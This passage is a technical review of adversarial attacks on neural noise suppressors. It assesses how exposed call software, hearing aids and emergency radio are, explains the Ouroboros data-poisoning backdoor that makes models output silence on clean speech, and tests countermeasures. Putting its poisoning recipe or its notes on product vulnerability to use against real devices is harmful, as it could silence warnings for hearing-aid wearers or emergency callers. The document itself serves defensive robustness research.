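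Against the recogniser alone, prediction did most of the damage that an attacker who knew the whole utterance could do. Swapping the noise between recordings reduced the error rate from 80.2% to 35.0%, which shows that the noise was matched to the speech around it. People who transcribed the speech made only 4% more errors with the noise than without it. *VSMask* (2023) later applied prediction to another live task, protecting voices from cloning.

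The test in the suppressor column is the closest anyone has come to a live attack on noise suppression. Chiquier and colleagues retrained their network for it with the suppressor included. Prediction even beat PGD on the whole utterance, but PGD ran for only 30 steps, while Schwarzer and colleagues used thousands. The scores also don't show that the suppressor's output was unintelligible to people, since the noise may have passed through the suppressor and confused only the recogniser. Chiquier and colleagues also played the noise in real rooms, but they give only example transcripts and no error rate.

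Predicted noise would be harder to hide than to make effective. Chiquier and colleagues limited its amplitude to 0.8% of the speech's peak and compared the sound to a quiet air conditioner, whereas Schwarzer's perturbations have to stay under the masking thresholds of the speech they accompany. A predictor can't measure those thresholds because it generates the noise before that speech is spoken. If the speaker pauses unexpectedly, noise meant to be masked by a vowel plays during silence. Speech the predictor has already received can't mask the noise either, because the noise starts half a second later and forward masking lasts at most 100 milliseconds in Schwarzer's model.

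## Exposure of real speech systems

Nobody seems to have documented an attack on a noise suppressor in everyday use, or published a test of adversarial noise on a commercial one. Researchers have sent adversarial commands through Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet, but they were targeting the speech recognisers at the other end. The lack of tests doesn't mean that commercial suppressors are robust. Anyone could run a basic test by joining a call from two computers, feeding altered recordings into one and recording what the other plays. Until someone does, the best evidence is what companies disclose about their products.

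### Video and telephone calls

Microsoft Teams runs a neural suppressor by default on Windows, Mac and iOS. Golestaneh (2022), in *Expanding background noise suppression across platforms and scenarios*, called it the most widely used AI feature in Teams, which then had over 270 million active users. Microsoft has published a dataset for training and testing suppressors, but Golestaneh does not mention releasing the model. An attacker could train a substitute model on the published data, although quiet perturbations have so far failed to transfer even between versions of one suppressor.

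Teams can also filter out other people's voices. Users create a voice profile by reading a text aloud for about 30 seconds, and Teams then keeps the voice that matches it. Because the output depends on the profile as well as the recording, an attacker would presumably need the profile or a good imitation of it to design an attack.

In Google Meet, noise cancellation is on by default for business plans and off for education plans. Google says that processing may switch between the user's device and the cloud, but doesn't say whether the same model runs in both places. If the models differ, a perturbation made for one would probably stop working after a switch. A model on the device is also harder to keep secret, because a skilled attacker may be able to extract the weights from the software. Krisp's noise cancellation also runs on the user's device, so it carries the same risk. In July 2025,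 Krisp reported more than 200 million devices and 80 billion minutes of conversation a month.

Some telephony tools include noise suppressors with open weights. In August 2026, Twilio (2026), which sells tools for building calls into other software, released ready-made components that let developers use either a licensed version of Krisp or RNNoise, an open-source network. An attacker has white-box access to RNNoise, but none of the attacks described so far targeted it.

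Most of these suppressors clean the sound from the speaker's own microphone, so an outsider would have to play the perturbation in the same room, with all the difficulties of real playback. Malicious software on the speaker's computer could add it digitally, but such software could also mute the speaker. A doctored video played through screen sharing wouldn't reach Meet's suppressor, because Google leaves that audio unprocessed.

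Twilio's components can also clean incoming audio, so someone at the other end of a call can add the perturbation directly to an audio file instead of playing it through a loudspeaker in a room. The call's codec may remove it, however. Callers have little reason to garble their own speech, so the more plausible target is a recorded message that someone else has tampered with.

In a live conversation, a garbled sentence usually causes a delay of a few seconds, because the listener asks the speaker to repeat it. A perturbation made for the first version is unlikely to work on the repetition. Replaying a recorded message doesn't help, because it replays the perturbation too. On an emergency call, even a short delay could be much more harmful.

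### Hearing aids

Manufacturers already sell hearing aids with neural noise suppression, which Schwarzer and colleagues describe as a potential future use. In August 2024, Phonak launched what it called the first hearing aid with a dedicated chip for separating speech from noise in real time (Phonak, 2024). Its neural network had 4.5 million connections and was trained on over 22 million sound samples. If each connection is one parameter, the network was larger than MP-SENet and about half the size of Full-SubNet+.

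Other manufacturers have followed. Starkey announced Omega AI, a hearing aid with a deep neural network, in October 2025 (Fortune, 2025). GN announced ReSound Sensia, which combines neural noise reduction with four microphones (GN, 2026). HearingTracker describes Oticon's Reveal as its third generation of AI sound processing. Phonak's parent company, Sonova, launched its own third generation, EON, in August 2026 (Sonova, 2026) and extended its real-time AI to a remote microphone in October (Sonova, 2026).

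Public weights are unlikely in this market. Sonova calls its technology proprietary and says it owns everything from the training pipeline to the chip, though it doesn't mention the weights. EON's network has been retrained, so a quiet perturbation made for the previous generation would probably not work on it, judging by the failed transfer between versions of Demucs.

Anyone near the wearer could play sound into the microphones, though head movements would make an attack harder. Having several microphones would also make it harder, because the perturbation reaches each one at a slightly different time. The suppressors that Schwarzer and colleagues attacked take a single channel, so their results don't show how well an attack would work on a device like ReSound Sensia. According to Phonak (2026), EON analyses the surroundings and activates different features in different situations, so the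 neural suppressor may not always be on.

EON can receive Bluetooth audio, wireless microphones and Auracast, a system for broadcasting sound to hearing aids in places such as theatres and airports. An attacker who altered an airport's broadcast could deliver the same perturbation to every listener, without room echo or timing problems. The attack would work only if broadcast sound passes through the neural suppressor, and Phonak doesn't say whether it does.

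Someone who controls a broadcast could use adversarial noise to garble an announcement only for people whose hearing aids run the targeted model. If the attacker replaced the announcement instead, everyone would hear the change. Staff who checked the garbled announcement by ear would notice nothing wrong, and a wearer who heard gibberish would probably blame the hearing aid.

An attack on a hearing aid could do more harm than one on a video call, because users may depend on the device to hear warnings and can't ask for a loudspeaker announcement to be repeated. Phonak says, based on its own research, that users are twice as likely to understand every word with its neural processing as without it. If the true benefit is close to that, losing it in a noisy station would matter even if the attack did no other damage.

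### Air traffic control and emergency radio

Schwarzer and colleagues cite studies of neural speech enhancement for air traffic control and for emergency crews, and see these channels as attractive targets because much of the speech consists of standard phrases. The studies don't show that such systems have been deployed, or whether future ones would use public weights.

An attacker could reach the suppressor only by transmitting on the same frequency, playing noise near the speaker's microphone or tampering with the equipment. Someone with a transmitter could also block the channel with ordinary noise, which requires no knowledge of the model. Hidden noise would have an advantage only if the attacker wanted to garble the speech for one listener while keeping it normal for others and on recordings.

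Pilots read clearances back to the controller, so a garbled clearance would normally be repeated, though this takes time on a busy frequency. A missed order to leave could be fatal for firefighters inside a burning building.

### What secrecy protects

Schwarzer and colleagues call the failure of attacks to transfer between models "cold comfort", because attackers can always get the gradients of an open-source model. They conclude that nobody should use open-source suppressors in safety-critical products such as hearing aids without additional defences.

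This argument is strong for a product that uses published weights without changes. Even if the maker doesn't disclose the model, an attacker could send a few recordings through the product and compare the output with that of every well-known open model. A close match would identify the model and give the attacker white-box access.

The argument is weaker for a product built on a retrained open model, which is only a grey-box target. In Takahashi and colleagues' music experiments, retraining removed most of the damage from a ready-made perturbation, so a company could gain some protection by keeping its retrained weights private.

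Many companies would probably fine-tune the published weights because that is cheaper than training from scratch. A fine-tuned model may stay close to the original, so a perturbation computed on the original could transfer to it better than perturbations did in these experiments. Nobody seems to have tested this on a noise suppressor.

Schwarzer and colleagues also write that many systems in high-stakes uses rely on open-source models. The product announcements support this only in part. RNNoise is an open option for telephone software, but Krisp and Sonova sell proprietary technology, and Microsoft and Google don't appear to have published the weights of their suppressors. The white-box results therefore apply directly to some products and only indirectly to the largest ones. Secrecy also keeps independent researchers from measuring how robust those products are.

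### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data doesn't need the model's weights or a perturbation. Zhou and colleagues call their version of this attack Ouroboros. They assume the attacker supplies part of the training data but doesn't know the architecture, can't change the training program and has no access to the finished product.

Ouroboros ranks the training pairs of noisy and clean speech by background SNR, takes the tenth with the least noise and replaces each of them as follows:

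(noisy speech, clean speech) → (clean speech, silence)

The network learns to clean noisy speech as usual but to output silence when its input is already clean. Such a hidden rule is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it, here ordinary speech in a quiet place, is called the trigger.

Zhou and colleagues tested four suppressors on two datasets, VoiceBank-DEMAND and WSJ0-CHiME3. They counted an output as silent if its average level was at most 1/2,000 of full scale. To measure the side effects, they compared PESQ scores on noisy speech with those of an unpoisoned model:

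| Model | Silenced, VoiceBank | PESQ change | Silenced, WSJ0 | PESQ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-SENet | 99.88% | −1.52% | 100% | −2.06% |
| SEMamba | 99.27% | −1.96% | 100% | −2.17% |
| CMGAN | 99.39% | −0.26% | 100% | +1.31% |
| FlowSE | 100% | +1.80% | 100% | −0.09% |

The backdoor worked almost every time and changed denoising quality by at most about 2%, a difference a developer could easily attribute to chance. On CMGAN, poisoning 2% of the pairs was enough for a high success rate.

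The choice of pairs mattered more. When the researchers poisoned a random tenth of the VoiceBank pairs, the success rate on CMGAN fell from 99.39% to 76.33%, possibly because the network normally learns to leave clean speech alone from pairs with little noise, and a random selection leaves most of these unpoisoned. That can't be the full explanation, because poisoning the noisiest pairs also worked better than a random choice, with a success rate of 91.87%.

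The backdoor also worked on new recordings. Zhou and colleagues used a smartphone in a quiet room to record 60 voices, split evenly between male and female and between Chinese and English. The poisoned FlowSE silenced all 60, and the poisoned MP-SENet silenced 58. This is better evidence of a real-world effect than any perturbation attack on a suppressor has produced, though all the recordings came from one type of setting.

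The trigger is so common that the attack would be hard to hide. A developer who tested the product in a quiet office would hear nothing and start looking for the cause. Tests that use only noisy speech, like the PESQ comparison above, would miss the backdoor, but adding a few clean recordings to the test set would expose it. The attacker also can't choose whom the attack affects or when. A rarer trigger would be harder to find in testing, but the attacker might then have to play it to the victim's device.

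The method also assumes that the developer trains on ready-made pairs of input and target recordings, but many developers collect speech and noise separately and mix them during training. An attacker who could tamper only with those collections would need another way to pair clean speech with silence.

Once the backdoor is in a model, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove it. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned two poisoned models with 20% clean data, meaning data without poisoned pairs. On VoiceBank, the success rate fell from 99.39% to 84.70% for CMGAN and from 99.27% to 98.18% for SEMamba. On WSJ0, it stayed at 100% and 99.85%. (Filtering the input at run time helped more in one test but still left 44% of the attacks successful.)

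This result isn't surprising if the fine-tuning data consisted mostly of noisy mixtures, because little in that data would contradict the hidden rule. A developer could add pairs in which clean speech is both the input and the correct output, but the researchers don't report trying this. Their result means that a company can't count on fine-tuning to make a downloaded model safe, even if fine-tuning weakens perturbations computed on the original model.

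Zhou and colleagues also replaced silence with a spoken phrase, "this is a test". Whisper transcribed exactly that phrase from 84.15% of CMGAN's outputs and 46.24% of FlowSE's. The researchers suspect that FlowSE's figure is lower because they made its target phrase with a lower-quality speech synthesiser. That is plausible, so the two percentages can't show which model is more vulnerable.

Poisoning the model to output a fixed phrase is more reliable than using a quiet perturbation to replace a sentence, which has not worked so far. It is also much cruder, since the model outputs the same phrase whatever the speaker says. An attacker couldn't use it to change one word of an instruction, and listeners would soon notice that every clean sentence came out the same.

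### Using the noise for protection

Some researchers who developed these attacks wanted to use them to protect people. Takahashi and colleagues suggested that musicians could add adversarial noise to their songs to stop others from extracting and reusing the vocals. Dong and colleagues wanted to hide private conversations from eavesdropping phone apps.

Weak transfer between models is a serious problem for someone who wants protection, because they usually don't know which model the other side will use, whereas an attacker can pick a victim whose model they know. The perturbation Takahashi and colleagues made for Demucs barely affected two other separation networks, and they acknowledge that protection would require better transfer.

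Dong and colleagues welcomed weak transfer between models because it lets a trusted organisation's suppressor keep working. But they concede in their conclusion that they don't know which suppressors are in common use, and that a practical method would have to work on all of them. They propose computing future perturbations against several hostile models while leaving one friendly model unaffected. The friendly model would have to remain secret, because a spy who obtained it could still recover all the speech.

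Even if the attack transferred better, an app could avoid it by skipping the suppressor. The perturbation is meant to ruin the suppressor's output, but the original words are still in the recording. Schwarzer and colleagues found that Whisper transcribed the attacked input about as well as the original. An app could therefore transcribe both the raw recording and the cleaned one, then keep whichever transcript made more sense.

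Attacking the speech recogniser directly avoids this weakness. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao et al., 2025) presents AudioShield, a program that alters a user's speech before it reaches the call software. One network compresses the speech into a short code, AudioShield adds a perturbation to that code, and a second network turns the result back into sound. The perturbation is the same for every sentence, so the program can work during a live call.

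AudioShield succeeded more than 75% of the time against commercial recognisers from Google, Amazon, iFlytek and Alibaba, although the researchers had no access to the models. When they played the altered speech through the air, the average success rate was 69%. Jin and colleagues could alter the sound much more than a hidden attack allows, because the speaker has agreed to the change and the listener only needs to understand the words. Their results suggest that protection is easier when the noise doesn't have to be inaudible, but they don't show that similar noise would transfer between suppressors.

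Musicians have less freedom, because a song has to sound right. They also can't change the perturbation in copies they have already sold, while anyone who wants the vocals can try several separation programs and keep the best result. Suppose a perturbation has an 80% chance of defeating each program, independently of the others. The chance that it defeats five programs is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the chance that it defeats every available program keeps falling as new ones appear.

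## Tests of countermeasures

There is little direct evidence on how to protect noise suppressors. Schwarzer and colleagues tested one countermeasure on them, adding white noise to the input. Evidence on most other candidates comes from speech recognisers, image models and speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. Those results show which countermeasures might work on a suppressor, but not how effective they would be.

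### Adding white noise

White noise adds an independent random number to every sample. In Schwarzer's test, the program added it to the attacked recording just before the suppressor. The perturbation stays in the recording at full strength, so it isn't obvious why this should help. A rough explanation starts from the approximation

f(x + η + δ) ≈ f(x + η) + J(x + η) · δ

where η is the white noise and J lists how strongly each output sample responds to each input sample. If J were the same everywhere, δ would do equal damage with or without the noise. But a neural network's J depends on its input, and the search tuned δ to inputs very close to x. White noise moves the input much further than δ does, to a point where J is different and the tuning is probably wrong.

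Adding noise at an SNR of 15 dB, which has about 1/32 of the recording's energy, largely smoothed out the perturbations. At 0 dB, where the noise is as strong as the recording, the results were worse because the noise also damaged the speech. The defence's proportional effect was about the same under all three masking limits that Schwarzer and colleagues tried.

White noise raised the STOI of the attacked output but did not restore normal performance, and the levels that gave reasonable protection also weakened ordinary noise suppression. Without an attack, the suppressors raised STOI by only about 0.04, so a defence that brings the STOI change back to zero recovers nearly all of the lost STOI. But switching the suppressor off also gives a STOI change of zero, so the defence is useful only if its output is more pleasant or easier to follow than the raw recording, which STOI alone can't show.

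### Attackers who know about the noise

The attacker in this test did not know that the program would add noise. The result is an upper estimate of the protection, because an attacker who knew about the noise could design the perturbation to survive it. Schwarzer and colleagues expect such an adaptive attack to succeed, citing earlier successes in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020).

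An attacker can't predict the random numbers but can average the gradient over many draws of white noise, as researchers do when they attack diffusion models. Using 20 draws per step would lengthen a one-hour attack to about 20 hours for the same number of steps. Someone preparing an attack on a standard announcement could spend that long on it.

The attack might still fail under a strict limit on audibility. The device adds its noise after the microphone, so people near the speaker don't hear it and it can't help mask the perturbation. A perturbation that has to work for almost every draw of the noise will probably need to be louder than one tuned to a single input, and the masking thresholds may not allow that. Testing an averaged attack against the white-noise defence would show whether it fails.

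Some evidence on whether added noise can stop a determined attacker comes from speech recognition. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022) added faint random noise to a recogniser's input, with a standard deviation of 0.001 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. The attacker could change each sample by up to 0.01. After 500 attack steps, the noise had not lowered the word error rate, which was 101% with it and 98% without it. This result can't be applied directly to noise at 15 dB, because the noise in this test was much weaker than the perturbation. Noise at 15 dB is far stronger than a perturbation hidden below the masking thresholds.

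### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model during training and teach it to give the right output anyway. For a suppressor with weights w, they would look for

min over w of the average of [max over δ in D(x) of distance(f_w(x + δ), y)]

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current version of the model (the inner maximum) and training it as usual on the attacked recordings (the outer minimum). The suppressor runs as fast after this training as it did before.

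The inner attack makes training slow, though not prohibitively so. Schwarzer's attack on Demucs ran 20,000 steps in an hour, or 0.18 seconds per step for a ten-second clip. At that speed, attacking every clip in a 1,000-hour training set with seven steps would take about 126 hours per pass on one graphics card. Processing several clips at once would shorten this.

Joshi and colleagues ran the closest test to one on a noise suppressor. They put a denoiser in front of a speech recogniser, using a version of TasNet, one of the networks in Takahashi's transfer tests. They compared several ways of training the pair and always gave the attacker full knowledge of both networks. The table shows errors measured against the words actually spoken, with each sample changed by up to 0.01. All the defences include the faint random noise.

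| Defence | WER, no attack | WER, 7 attack steps | WER, 500 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 63.6% | 97.8% |
| Random noise only | 4.8% | 65.7% | 101.4% |
| Denoiser trained on stored attacks | 4.6% | 40.6% | 94.1% |
| Adversarially trained recogniser, no denoiser | 5.0% | 40.4% | 68.8% |
| Denoiser and recogniser trained together | 5.2% | 12.2% | 62.4% |
| Only the denoiser trained, through the recogniser | 5.7% | 10.3% | 25.4% |

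Training on a stored collection of attacks gave almost no protection against the 500-step attack. Training on newly generated attacks worked much better, and it worked best when it changed only the denoiser's weights. This added about one error per hundred words on clean speech. A test with only seven attack steps would have made the best defence look more than twice as good.

This is the most encouraging result for suppressors, because it shows that a network which outputs a waveform can learn to resist attackers who know its weights. But the denoiser was trained to help only one speech recogniser, and nobody listened to its output. The test used 100 clean utterances of read speech and limited the attack with a fixed cap on the change to each sample, rather than masking thresholds. When the attacker could change each sample by up to 0.1, which is easy to hear, the word error rate rose to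 83% even with the best defence.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, help explain why stored attacks are poor training material. They used perturbations that disguise a speaker's identity, and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate of speaker verification when false matches and false rejections are equally common. They trained FRCRN, one of the four designs in Schwarzer's experiments, to remove the perturbations. These are results for male speakers:

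| Audio given to the verifier | Perturbation optimised for each recording | Perturbation from a trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked speech | 56.7% | 18.6% |
| After FRCRN trained on ordinary noise | 56.6% | 18.1% |
| After FRCRN trained on stored attacks | 30.7% | 1.3% |

The equal error rate on the original speech was 1.2%. FRCRN trained on ordinary noise left the perturbations almost untouched, which is further evidence that a suppressor doesn't remove adversarial noise just because it is noise. After training on stored attacks, FRCRN removed the generator's perturbations almost completely, presumably because a fixed network produces a recognisable pattern. It removed just over half the energy of the individually optimised perturbations, which are the kind used to attack noise suppressors.

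### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns added noise into a mathematical guarantee. The program runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the outputs. For a classifier, it takes a vote. For a model that outputs one number, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses the average:

g(x) = E[f(x + e)]

where e is random noise. A small change to x barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it can't change g very much either.

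A suppressor outputs a whole signal, so its outputs for noisy copies of an input cannot be put to a vote, and averaging them can blur the result. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) proposed a method for such outputs and tested it on images and face detection. The method picks the output with the smallest median distance to the others. Suppose a ball of radius R around this output contains more than half of these outputs, and still does for every perturbation up to size ε. The chosen output can then move by at most 2R, because two balls that each contain more than half the outputs must overlap. The approximation the paper uses in practice raises the bound to 3R.

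To be sure that half the outputs stay inside after an attack, the ball has to contain a larger share p before it:

p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.5 + Δ) + ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the noise added to each sample, and Δ is a safety margin. With Δ = 0.05, p is about 87% when ε equals σ and 98% when ε is 2σ. When ε is much larger, p is so close to 100% that the procedure fails.

This limit makes the guarantee nearly useless for long recordings. A ten-second clip has 160,000 samples, so noise of σ per sample has a total strength of √160,000 · σ, or 400σ. If ε is 2σ, the noise has to be 200 times as strong as the perturbation, or 46 dB louder. Takahashi's perturbation was 37 dB below the music, so guaranteeing protection against one that strong in a ten-second clip would require noise 9 dB louder than the recording. White noise at a more tolerable 15 dB below the recording would guarantee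 protection only against perturbations at least 61 dB below it.

Smoothing may protect well beyond what it guarantees, since the calculation assumes the worst possible model. Running time is another obstacle. Kumar and Goldstein normally used 10,000 runs for each output and a million more for the guarantee. Certifying one example took them one to three minutes. Even with the smaller live version of Demucs, 10,000 runs on a quad-core processor would take 100 minutes for each second of speech.

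The guarantee also depends on the choice of distance. Bounding squared error would do little to protect intelligibility, for the same reason that squared error is a poor objective for an attack. A distance based on correlations would be more useful, and a simplified version of STOI could probably serve. Kumar and Goldstein show that their method can handle such distances, but with a looser bound, 10R for a comparable measure of image similarity. If the same factor of ten applied to STOI, nearly all the noisy outputs would have to score within 0.05 of the chosen one to guarantee that an attack changes the score by no more than 0.5.

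### Diffusion purification

AudioPure, from *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023), applies diffusion purification, which is also used on images, to audio. It adds a small amount of random noise to drown out the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on normal audio. Its tests used single spoken commands. WavePurifier later extended the idea to longer utterances, according to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026).

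*Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two stages of AudioPure, adding noise and then removing it. An attack raised a speaker verifier's equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%. The full purifier with one denoising step reduced the rate to 3.85%. Adding the same noise without removing it reduced the rate to 4.05%, in less than a tenth of the time. With three steps, the noise alone did slightly better than the full purifier (5.95% against 7.00%). The purifier's slight change in volume, applied without the noise, gave no protection.

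If this holds for suppressors, AudioPure would protect them little better than the white noise Schwarzer and colleagues tried, though its denoising stage might still make the result sound better. The attacks in this comparison also did not account for the purifier. When Lee and Kim computed the attacker's gradients properly, image purifiers lost much of their apparent protection.

On a graphics card, AudioPure took 0.08 to 0.21 seconds to process each second of sound, which is fast enough to keep up with a call. But a purifier that needs the whole utterance before it starts would add a delay as long as the utterance. One step of purification also raised the verifier's error rate on unattacked audio from 1.25% to 2.90%.

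### Detection by changing the input

A device could also try to detect an attack. WaveGuard, described in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), does this for speech recognisers. It alters the recording slightly, for example by lowering the sample rate, rounding the samples or filtering, and compares the transcripts before and after. The transcript of normal speech stays the same, but the transcript of an attacked recording changes a lot, sometimes back towards the words actually spoken, because the perturbation is more easily disrupted than the speech.

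For a suppressor, the device would compare f(x) with f(T(x)), where T is the alteration, and raise an alarm if the two outputs differ too much. White noise at 15 dB would be a natural choice for T, since it undoes much of the damage when the attacker isn't expecting it. The device would have to run the suppressor twice, which is demanding for a hearing aid. An attacker who knows T can look for a perturbation that makes both outputs unintelligible in the same way.

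### Neural codecs

A neural codec compresses sound with a neural network and may discard the perturbation. The encoder turns each short piece of sound into a list of numbers, and the codec replaces that list with the nearest entry in a codebook. A second codebook encodes the remaining error, a third encodes the error left after that, and so on. A perturbation too small to change which entries are chosen disappears completely.

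Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, passed audio through several codecs before it reached Whisper. Their results illustrate how much a defence's apparent strength can depend on the attack. The "unaware" attack below ignored the codec and changed each sample by up to 0.001. The "aware" attack could change samples by five times as much and computed gradients with Athalye's shortcut, which assumes that the codec leaves the sound unchanged.

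| Codec | WER, unaware attack | PESQ after unaware attack | WER, aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 4.12 | – |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 1.50 | 59.2% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 1.39 | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 2.47 | 7.1% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 2.93 | 7.0% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 3.33 | 7.0% |

With the neural codecs, the aware attack did less damage than the unaware one, even though its limit was much larger. An attacker with more knowledge and more freedom should do at least as well, so the search must have failed. The shortcut does not account for how codebook entries are selected.

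Prescott and colleagues replaced it with a better approximation. During the search, the codebook outputs a blend of its entries, with weights

wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ² / τ) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ² / τ)

where dⱼ is the distance to entry j. If two entries have squared distances of 1 and 2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, so a small change in the input shifts the blend and produces a usable gradient. At τ = 0.1 the nearer entry gets almost all the weight, as in the real codec. The search lowers τ gradually from 1 to 0.1, and the final test uses the real codec.

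This attack caused substantially more errors than the other two at low and medium numbers of codebooks. It also largely removed the advantage of a medium number, which had looked like the best setting under the unaware attack. Prescott and colleagues did not tune the attack for each codec, so a stronger one may exist.

A codec in front of a suppressor would also reduce sound quality, and improving sound quality is one of the main reasons to use a suppressor. Mimi kept a PESQ score of 3.33 out of about 4.6, and the other codecs scored lower. Codecs may be more useful against attacks played through a loudspeaker. EnCodec stopped Sadasivan's recorded attack at every setting, although that attack was not designed to account for the codec.

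### Switching between models

Quiet perturbations made for one suppressor fail against others, so Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that a device could hold several suppressors and either choose one at random or combine their outputs. They did not test either defence.

If a hearing aid chose randomly among four models for each sentence, a perturbation made for one model would work a quarter of the time. If an airport played a doctored announcement twice and each hearing aid chose a model again each time, about one wearer in 16 would hear gibberish both times. This is an improvement, but it may not be good enough for a hearing-aid company.

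Averaging the outputs would instead mix any garbled output with the clean ones. If three of four outputs contain the same clean speech and the fourth is equally loud gibberish, the speech in the average has three times the amplitude of the gibberish, making it 9.5 dB louder. Most listeners could probably follow the speech. The outputs would have to line up in time and phase, and the device would have to run all four models at once.

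The models also need to do the same job. Switching between Demucs, which removes room echo, and a suppressor that doesn't would make the echo come and go.

An attacker who has the weights of all the models could search for one perturbation that harms them all. Schwarzer and colleagues think this would be harder than attacking a single model, which is plausible because the same small perturbation would have to exploit several unrelated weaknesses. The added difficulty depends on the number and variety of the models, so a test should add models until the attack fails under a fixed masking limit.

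### Comparing the input with the output

A simpler safeguard could be for the device to compare the suppressor's output with the raw recording, and pass on the recording whenever the output no longer resembles it. This could work because the attack ruins the output but leaves the recording intelligible. The safeguard is an inference from Schwarzer's results, which include no test of it.

In a quiet place, the input is almost the same as the clean speech, so the output's STOI against the input should be close to 1 in normal use. During an average attack on Demucs, FRCRN or MP-SENet, it should be around zero or below, so a threshold of 0.5 would easily separate such attacks from normal use. An average attack on Full-SubNet+ would leave a score of about 0.5, right at the threshold.

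Passing on the raw recording does little harm. De Oliveira's listeners understood noisy speech better without suppression, so a false alarm would bring back the background noise but probably not make the words harder to follow. An attacker could trigger the safeguard on purpose, but this would only switch the suppressor off.

The check becomes less reliable as the background gets louder. At a background SNR of −10 dB, the noise has ten times the energy of the speech, so a good suppressor's output should be very unlike its input. A low threshold would avoid false alarms at that level but miss attacks. An attacker could also make the suppressor keep the background and remove the speech, so that the output still resembled the input although the words were gone.

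Sounds other than speech cause a similar problem. If a dog barks while nobody is talking, the right output is silence, but a naive check would play the bark. The device would also need a speech detector, which an attacker could target too.

An attacker who knows about the check can aim for output that scores just above the threshold. In a quiet place the check still limits the damage, because output that resembles the input must also resemble the clean speech. But the attempts to substitute a sentence produced speech that people could barely make out, yet its STOI scores were above 0.5. A safe threshold would therefore have to be well above 0.5, which would cause more false alarms.

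The check would also let the start of each garbled passage through, because STOI compares segments of a few hundred milliseconds and a hearing aid can't delay sound that long. An attack that removes a single short word might be over before the check could respond, and a score averaged over the whole sentence could miss it altogether.

The device should also compare volume, because STOI ignores it. A volume check would catch attacks that silence the output, as well as Zhou's poisoned models.

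The safeguard would be easiest to use for recorded messages and transcription, where a short delay doesn't matter. It protects only against perturbations aimed at the suppressor. T-SemAttack misleads the recogniser directly, so a transcription service that uses the raw recording would still be vulnerable.

### What a robustness test should report

The failures of earlier tests suggest what a developer should publish before calling a suppressor robust:

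- **The attacker's knowledge.** The main result should come from an attacker who knows the weights and every defence. Results for less informed attackers are useful only alongside it.
- **Proof that the search works.** With no limit on the noise, the attack should ruin every recording. Makarov's attack on a diffusion suppressor did not pass a similar check. The report should also show the damage after increasing numbers of steps, until more steps stop helping.
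- **How the attack handles obstacles to gradients.** If the suppressor uses random numbers, the developer should give the number of draws per step and score the result on new draws. If it contains a codec or has exploding gradients, the test should include more than one way of approximating the gradient, as well as an attack that uses only the model's outputs.
- **The worst result for each recording.** Several attacks may each succeed on different clips. Averaging each attack separately hides this, while keeping the most harmful perturbation for each clip does not.
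- **Audibility.** The same attack should run at several masking offsets, with a listening test at each, and with random noise of equal strength for comparison.
- **Intelligibility to people.** Listeners should transcribe the attacked input, the normal output and the attacked output. The results should cover quiet and noisy backgrounds, with and without echo, and include short changes to single words.
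- **The price of the defence.** This includes the loss of quality and intelligibility on ordinary recordings, the extra computing, the added delay in milliseconds and the rate of false alarms.
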